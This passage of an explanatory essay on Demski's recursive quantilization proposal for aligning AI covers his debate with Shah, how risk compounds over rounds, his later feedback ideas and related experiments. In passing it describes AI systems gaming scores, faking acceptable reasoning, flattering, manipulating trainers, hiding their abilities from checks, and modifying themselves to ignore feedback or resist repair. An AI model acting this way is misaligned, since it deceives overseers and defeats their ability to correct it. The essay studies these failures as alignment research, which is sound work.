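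This could put safe systems at a disadvantage. Humans should be able to understand every step in a safe HCH, so it could not use such concepts, while an unsafe competitor could. Christiano suggested learning how people would respond to huge amounts of data if they could absorb it. Demski would instead train the QASs directly on large amounts of data, and use feedback on their reasoning to exclude methods that people can't verify as safe.

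Demski acknowledged that those exclusions might bring the problem back. But in that case, he argued, humans could not endorse using the information through any reasoning they approve of, even after many rounds of improving their standards. He concluded that if an approach broadly like his couldn't use the information, "then no robustly aligned method can do it".

The argument assumes that the rounds would eventually find any form of reasoning that people would come to approve. But the first safe distribution could give the right QASs too little probability, or an early value function could reject a method that people would have accepted after more thought. In either case, the failure would come from this particular search, and another method might succeed.

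It also assumes that safe reasoning must be reasoning that humans would come to approve. If approval requires understanding each step, Demski's conclusion does not follow, because a method could be safe on other grounds. Approval might instead require only a good record or an outside safeguard, just as a patient may trust a doctor with a good record without being able to follow how she reached a diagnosis. The conclusion is then more plausible, but mostly because "robustly aligned" now means little more than "something people would have good reason to approve". Approval does not guarantee safety in either case, since a QAS could learn to produce reasoning that merely looks acceptable.

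The argument did appeal to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the proposal for his *Alignment Newsletter*. He thought doing as well as human reasoning allows was a more achievable aim than learning at every level. He was less convinced by the rest of the proposal, and he and Demski debated it at length in the comments.

### Can people judge the higher levels?

Demski had worried since 2018 that people would struggle to give useful feedback at the higher levels. To judge a distribution over plans, a person has to look at typical and unusual plans and check that they represent the whole. She also has to check that the distribution's code isn't optimizing for some goal of its own. To judge a distribution over distributions, she has to do the same for members that are already hard to inspect. Demski thought useful feedback at these levels would require a massive advance in tools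 for understanding AI systems. In *Learning Normativity*, he wrote that people might be able to label only very simple examples, and the system would have to generalize to cases they could not understand.

Shah objected that people thinking about abstract methods often miss considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case. Demski agreed that this was a significant barrier, but said the system only had to be able to accept feedback at any level, and could generalize to levels where it received none. Shah asked whether Demski would be happy to stop at level five if people could say nothing useful about level six. Demski said that would depend on why they couldn't. If people couldn't keep that many levels in mind, he would want the system to reason as though it had received the feedback they would give with better memories. But he recognized that it might instead learn to copy their incompetence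 at the higher levels.

He suggested that the system might extrapolate from how people reason at one level to the level above, since people probably approve of the ways they reason. It would also have to learn the exceptions, which are habits of thought that people don't endorse. Some feedback, such as advice on handling probabilities, applies at every level anyway.

Shah still couldn't see how feedback on one part of the tree would affect the others, and Demski admitted that he hadn't explained it in his post. He answered that a QAS has to be compact but ready for questions at any level, so it must reuse the same machinery. If people correct a third-level judgment, the correction counts against QASs that would repeat the mistake, and the flaw behind the mistake probably affects other levels too. The correction is also an example of good fourth-level judgment, since it shows how to assess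 the third level, and a good fifth level should approve of a fourth level that would make the same correction. Information could plausibly spread between levels this way, but whether the intended lesson would spread is an empirical question, because a network could reuse a misunderstanding just as easily.

### Could early feedback lock in a mistake?

Shah worried that a few bad early examples could teach the system to ignore people, because early feedback shapes how it interprets everything that comes later. He said that if the order of feedback matters, early mistakes can become permanent, but if it doesn't, the system can't improve its interpretation over time.

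Demski's solution was to restart training whenever people add feedback. All the feedback, old and new, goes into one pool. In the first round, the system interprets the whole pool literally, and in each later round it goes through the pool again with a better interpretation. The order of the feedback then has no effect, but the interpretation still improves from round to round. Demski agreed that Shah's objection applied to the system in the original post, which did not restart, but thought it did not apply to this version.

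Shah was not persuaded. He suspected that they had different procedures in mind and decided that finding the misunderstanding wasn't worth the effort. Demski seems to be right on the narrow question of order. If the system has learned to dismiss complaints about flattery, a restart applies the literal value function to those complaints again, before any QAS can discount them. But people still have to notice the problem, and a bad rule for turning feedback into scores will be just as bad after every restart. Demski also said that restarting every time would be impractical, so a real system could only approximate it.

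### Would a simpler method be good enough?

Shah thought Demski was asking for more than safety required. In his view, a system with a reasonable notion of being helpful or corrigible would probably be fine, and treating feedback as uncertain might provide much of the benefit. He pointed to Boltzmann rationality, a standard model in which people choose better options more often but sometimes choose worse ones.

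Demski replied that this model always treats the most likely choice as the best one. On a puzzle that most people get wrong, it would conclude that they prefer the wrong answer. Shah agreed that the model would eventually fail and said designers should update it as systems became more capable. He didn't expect to find a method that worked at every level of capability. He wanted designers to be able to notice when a method stopped working, repair it and continue. This requires a system that doesn't resist the repair. For example, a system could act freely only in situations on an approved list and otherwise fall back on a safe default. Designers would extend the list as they gained confidence. If the method failed to keep up, the system would be less useful but not dangerous.

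This plan depends on knowing how capable the system is. Demski thought that even a system slightly smarter than any human could do great harm if its values were somewhat wrong, for instance by steering alignment research in a bad direction. Shah replied that designers could inspect a system's thinking, test it in hypothetical situations and use earlier versions to help them understand later ones. He expected any harmful tendency that survived these checks to have little effect. Demski answered that the checks might fail if the system was more intelligent than expected, because its performance might not show its full abilities. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, imitated many kinds of writers, which suggested to him that it knew more than any single imitation showed.

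Shah said this made sense. He thought the central issue was whether safety techniques could withstand large increases in computing power, model size and data, and he and Demski never settled it. Demski doubted that designers could know a system was still within the range their techniques could handle. Recursive quantilization would not remove that doubt, because its designers would also have to judge how far they could amplify the system before it stopped responding to human feedback.

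Shah also asked what the proposal would add to learning from comparisons, in which people choose the better of two outputs and the system learns to predict their choices. He argued that a simple training method can produce a model with a more sophisticated understanding than the method contains. GPT-3, for instance, might learn from comparisons to follow what people mean by their instructions. Demski answered that such training would not account for errors that people acknowledge, such as judging more harshly before lunch. Shah thought that learning from comparisons could also incorporate whatever people say about better reasoning. Demski's objection has some force, because if people reliably prefer flattering answers, comparisons will reward flattery even when they say they don't want it. But a model might still learn to respect the stated wish, and neither of them had experimental evidence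 of whether the comparisons or the stated wish would have more influence.

Demski conceded a more basic problem. Both his scheme and Christiano's might need a starting system so good at judging its own reasoning that building it would require a way to align superhuman AI, which would make both schemes unnecessary. He credited the argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, who had made it against iterated amplification. Demski added that if Shah was right that people could align gradually more capable systems with gradually better tools, one of those systems might eventually be good enough to serve as the starting point.

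## Why repeated quantilization may lose its guarantee, and what followed

By the end of *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski had begun to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong starting point. Taylor's bound of c/q on the chance of catastrophe covers a single round, but recursive quantilization repeats rounds until the result stops changing, and each round adds risk.

### How the risk accumulates

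A simple illustration, which is not in Demski's post, shows how fast the bound can fail. Call a QAS bad if it is catastrophic or would pass serious faults on to the next round. Let e = c/q be the risk that a round adds when its inputs are good, and suppose that a bad input always gives a bad output. Each round after the first relies on two QASs from the round before. If r is the chance that a QAS from one round is bad, then for the next round:

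r(next) ≤ 2r + e

If the humans' own inputs are good, the bound is e after the first round, 3e after the second, 7e after the third and (2ⁿ − 1)e after n rounds. The multiplier is the number of quantilization steps in a tree of n rounds, since a failure at any of them spoils the final result.

If e is 0.00001, the bound is about 1% after 10 rounds and 66% after 16. By round 17 it exceeds 100% and gives no protection. The actual risk could be much lower than the bound, but if every step failed independently at the full rate e, the chance of a bad result at round 17 would be about 73%.

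Demski suggested that the total risk might stay negligible, even over infinitely many rounds, if the risk from each round fell quickly enough. If each round very probably improves the value functions and safe distributions, the system should get better at recognizing catastrophes. In later rounds, it could then select against dangers that it could only hedge against earlier by optimizing weakly. He did not see how to show that the risk would fall quickly enough.

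In the illustration, halving e every round delays the failure by only one round, to round 18. The first round's error keeps doubling, so the bound would pass 1 by then even if later rounds made no new mistakes. The system would have to repair inherited faults as well as avoid new ones.

Suppose instead that one bad input spoils the output only a quarter of the time. Ignoring the rare cases where both inputs are bad, the bound becomes roughly r/2 + e, and it settles near 2e no matter how many rounds follow. The bound settles only if the chance of spoiling the output is below 50%. At 45%, it settles near 10e. At 50%, it grows by e every round, and above 50% it grows exponentially.

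Assuming that a bad value function always does damage may be too pessimistic, because Taylor's bound holds for any value function. If only unsafe distributions spread faults, the bound grows by e per round and takes 100,000 rounds to reach 1. Halving e each round would then keep the total below 2e, as Demski hoped. But this requirement for a safe distribution is very demanding, because nearly every QAS in it would have to propose a distribution that is safe in the same sense, and so on through every later round.

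### Value drift and the basin of attraction

An ordinary quantilizer relies on random choices from the safe distribution being mediocre at worst. Demski thought this assumption would fail in the recursive setting. A random choice might produce a poor value function, which selects a bad QAS, which then supplies the value function or safe distribution for another step. He saw no built-in correction, because a poor enough value function or safe distribution will make the output poor. One reader compared the problem to evolution, where organisms can't change themselves arbitrarily within a generation, but little limits where a species ends up over many generations.

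Any correction would have to come from a basin of attraction like the one Wentworth hoped for. Demski said such a basin requires safe distributions that always give good QASs a non-negligible probability, and value functions that keep enough of the right principles to correct the errors that chance introduces. Suppose a QAS picks up a habit of flattery. The next round can remove the habit only if its value function still penalizes undeserved praise and its safe distribution includes honest QASs. The human-supplied distribution is therefore extremely hard to design, because it has to put the system inside the basin with very high probability.

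Demski and Scott Garrabrant had raised related doubts in *Embedded Agency* (2019). They noted that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds other agents. Recursive quantilization partly avoids this problem because the training procedure applies the quantilizer each round, whether or not the QASs would choose to. But the procedure does not control what the final QAS builds. Demski and Garrabrant also described q as a knob that seems to improve performance as the designer turns it, while the risk rises until a possibly sudden failure. In one version of Demski's model, a third QAS supplies q, so the system makes this adjustment itself.

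### When good systems are rarer than catastrophic ones

Demski's other main argument applies even to the first round. A useful QAS has to fit the human data closely enough to stay in the intended basin. But many other value systems are presumably just as coherent, with basins of similar size. QASs that lead to these may fit the data less well, but there are far more of them, and Demski counted them all as catastrophic.

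Suppose that one QAS in a billion is well aligned and one in a million is coherent but wrong. Then no setting of q gives both safety and a good chance of success. Selecting mostly aligned systems requires a q of about one in a billion, but then the bound c/q is 1,000, which is useless as a limit on a probability. Raising q to one in 10,000 lowers the bound to 1%, but then at most one draw in 100,000 is aligned, even if the value function ranks every aligned system first.

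A very good value function could still find the aligned systems, but the designers would then have to trust it completely, which quantilizers were supposed to make unnecessary. Alternatively, the designers could start with a safe distribution in which aligned systems are already common, so that most of the alignment work happens before quantilization begins.

Demski added three shorter concerns:

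- **Consistency over time.** Each round rebuilds its picture of good reasoning from the principles of the round before. Nothing guarantees that successive rounds will avoid a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. For example, a system might pay $60 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains, then sell it for $40 a round later without having learned anything about the weather.
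- **Partial models.** A quantilizer returns a single QAS, which has to be good at everything. It has no natural way to combine one expert on medicine with another on law.
- **Beliefs.** The design puts optimization at the center and leaves the system's model of the world at the side, which makes it hard to see how new information changes what the system believes.

### Demski's repairs

In the comments, Demski suggested starting from a reasonably good QAS and drawing only from systems close to it. The quantilizer would then have to improve a good system instead of finding one among a billion. Aligned systems would no longer need to be common overall, as long as catastrophic changes were rare near an aligned one.

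This requires a starting QAS in the same format as the systems under training, probably a large neural network, although it would be easier to write the first value function and safe distribution in ordinary code. It also requires a measure of distance under which close systems are safe. A small change to a network's weights might reverse its value function, so Demski preferred to measure distance by comparing systems' answers, even though this makes sampling harder.

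Similar answers may not be enough either, because a QAS could keep its value function almost unchanged but alter it to prefer successors whose value functions are reversed. Designers could also compare the answers of each system's successors, and then of their successors, but each extra generation makes sampling much harder even as it makes a hidden reversal less likely.

To fix this, Demski next proposed requiring every round to improve on the last, and stopping when the system can't safely rule out its current and past QASs. This is roughly like setting q to 50% or less, but the right q depends on how good the current QAS is. If it outscores 95% of its neighbors, q has to be below 5%, and the bound is at least 20 times c. As the system improves, fewer neighbors beat it, so the bound gets worse unless catastrophic neighbors become rarer at the same pace.

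He also considered requiring improvement in four respects at once: answers to example questions, the safety of the system's thinking, its safe distributions and its value functions. If one neighbor in ten is better in any given respect and the four are independent, only one in 10,000 is better in all four. The process would often stop early, which is safe but may leave the system too weak to be useful.

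The last repair was to require the risk of catastrophe to fall each round, perhaps by half. Demski had not worked out how the risks would add up. If the requirement covered the whole risk, including inherited faults, the total over all rounds would stay below twice the first round's risk. But earlier QASs would have to estimate that risk, so the first one would already need to be good at it, and one bad estimate could itself be a catastrophe. Ordinary testing would not help much, because telling a risk of one in 100,000 from one in 200,000 would take around a million trials.

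The repairs make the proposal more plausible because the quantilizer has to do much less. They also shift most of the difficulty to the starting system, which would need to be nearly aligned and good at judging catastrophic risk before the process began.

### Saarinen's comparison

Joel Saarinen's *Value learning in the absence of ground truth* (2024) compared the proposal with two theories from philosophy. Saarinen doubted that there is one fixed set of human values for an AI to learn, and looked for methods that could work well without assuming one.

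One theory, from Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms, explains how people settle on a convention when they can't compare how much each of them wants something. For example, if Alice and Bob both want the last cookie, each starts with a view of how much is at stake for the other, and they take turns adjusting their views until they agree on an exchange rate. Saarinen objected that two people who could safely rob a bank might agree to do it, at everyone else's expense. In the other theory, from Richard Pettigrew, a person decides by weighing the preferences of her past, present and future selves, and nothing excludes a future self with terrible values.

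Saarinen ranked recursive quantilization the most promising of the three because it describes how values could improve and treats no values as final. It also looked harder to implement than the others. The post describes QASs as a kind of quantilizer, but in Demski's model the quantilizer is the procedure that selects among them.

The ranking is weak evidence that the proposal would work. Saarinen assumed that each layer improves on the one before because the earlier layer has vetted it, an assumption Demski had come to doubt. Saarinen also counted the ability to add another layer as openness to change. But once the process has settled, adding a layer changes nothing, so the system can learn more only from new feedback.

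Saarinen planned a small experiment on all three approaches and promised to post the results later. As of late October 2026, Saarinen's LessWrong page still listed only *Value learning in the absence of ground truth*.

### Demski's later work

Demski kept the larger agenda but seems to have dropped the quantilization mechanism. *Recursive Quantilizers II* is the third of ten posts in his sequence *Pointing at Normativity* as of May 2026, and none of the later titles mentions quantilizers.

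The closest successor is "Complete Feedback", a short 2024 post based on logical induction, a theory that treats beliefs as prices in a betting market. Traders buy and sell claims, and those who bet well gain influence over the prices. Feedback is complete if the person training the system can add any trader, including one that cancels out another trader's bets. She can then directly oppose any hypothesis, even the reward-button model from Demski's wireheading example, which rewards alone cannot rule out.

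Using a market keeps the aim of process-level feedback without the tree of selections. It also helps with the three shorter concerns about quantilizers, because traders can specialize, the prices are the system's beliefs, and the theory limits how much any efficient trader can exploit the market over time.

Demski presented complete feedback as necessary for safety but not sufficient. A trader that manipulates people into supporting it can still gain influence unless someone notices. The system also has to learn which feedback is legitimate, and he did not know how to give it a notion of legitimacy without creating a new danger. It may decide, possibly wrongly, that some future feedback will be corrupt and modify itself to ignore that feedback. In the comments, Demski argued that partial feedback always leaves some harmful hypotheses that trainers can't rule out. A commenter then worried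 that if a system is edited against the objective that trains it, further training might bypass the edit.

"Judgements: Merging Prediction & Evidence", the most recent post in the sequence, argued that the same thing can be both a prediction and evidence. When Alice buys a stock, she predicts that its price will rise, and her purchase is also evidence about whether earlier prices were right. Human feedback could work the same way, counting as evidence about values while remaining open to correction. This addresses the problem that feedback can be reinterpreted, and it does so without a fixed order of rounds, but Demski had not turned it into a complete design.

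### Evidence on the parts it would need

Nobody appears to have published an implementation of recursive quantilization. Several experiments are relevant to things it would rely on, but none tests the proposal itself.

Ryan Carey tested ordinary, single-round quantilizers in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019). Carey took three simulated tasks and gave the learning systems a score that differed from the real goal:

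| Task | Score given to the system | Real goal | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly | 901 |
| Hopper, a simulated walking robot | Forward lean at the ankle | Stay up and travel far | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Points, without trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

Systems that maximized the score exploited it. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers learned to imitate only the top-scoring demonstrations, with q as low as 0.01, and did better on the real goal in all three tasks.

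The quantilizers compared less favorably with imitating all the demonstrations. Only the Hopper quantilizer with q at 0.01 clearly beat imitation. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including Video Pinball, the only task where Taylor's guarantee applied. Carey noted that a trained network only approximates the ideal quantilizer. Demski's practical version would have to make a similar approximation every round.

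Best-of-N sampling, a method used with language models, is closely related to quantilization. A model writes N answers, and a second model, trained to predict human ratings, picks the best. An answer can win only if it appears among the N draws, so it becomes at most N times as likely as before, which is the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 finding by Dubois and colleagues that, with a realistic 25% noise in the human ratings, performance got worse once N passed 16. Even fairly mild selection can therefore be too strong when the value function is imperfect.

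*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a remedy that lowers the predicted rating of unusual answers, where the rating model is least reliable. This adds information about where the value function fails, and Taylor's theorem implies that a designer needs such information to do better than a quantilizer. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a capable enough agent maximizing a misspecified reward causes catastrophe unless the reward contains an astronomical amount of information. An agent with suitably limited capabilities can still do better than the status quo. That supports mild optimization, but recursive quantilization is meant to make systems more capable with each round.

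*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on accumulating faults. It found that language models repeatedly trained on their own safe outputs can become less safe over successive rounds, even when the initial model did not appear unsafe. The experiments covered two model families with up to 32 billion parameters. The procedure had no equivalent of Demski's value functions, which are supposed to catch such faults, but the results show that starting with safe-looking material is not enough to keep later rounds safe.

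Whether AI systems could catch the faults depends partly on how well they judge one another's reasoning. *TASTE* (2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests a related skill by asking models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, both among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance. Baig and colleagues estimated that researchers themselves agreed only 53% of the time at first, and 68% after they discussed their disagreements and the team kept only the judgments they felt strongly about. Judging a QAS is a different task, but it also requires assessing ideas that nobody can easily check.

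Demski also wanted people to inspect the networks themselves and label harmful ones. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda explained why his team at Google DeepMind had stopped aiming for a complete understanding of models and turned to methods it could test on specific safety problems. He drew on Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet's awareness of being tested, where a simple adjustment to the model's internal activity worked better than more complex methods. Simple tools might help people give some useful feedback on a network's reasoning, but certifying a QAS as safe by inspection would probably take the fuller understanding that Nanda's team has stopped pursuing.
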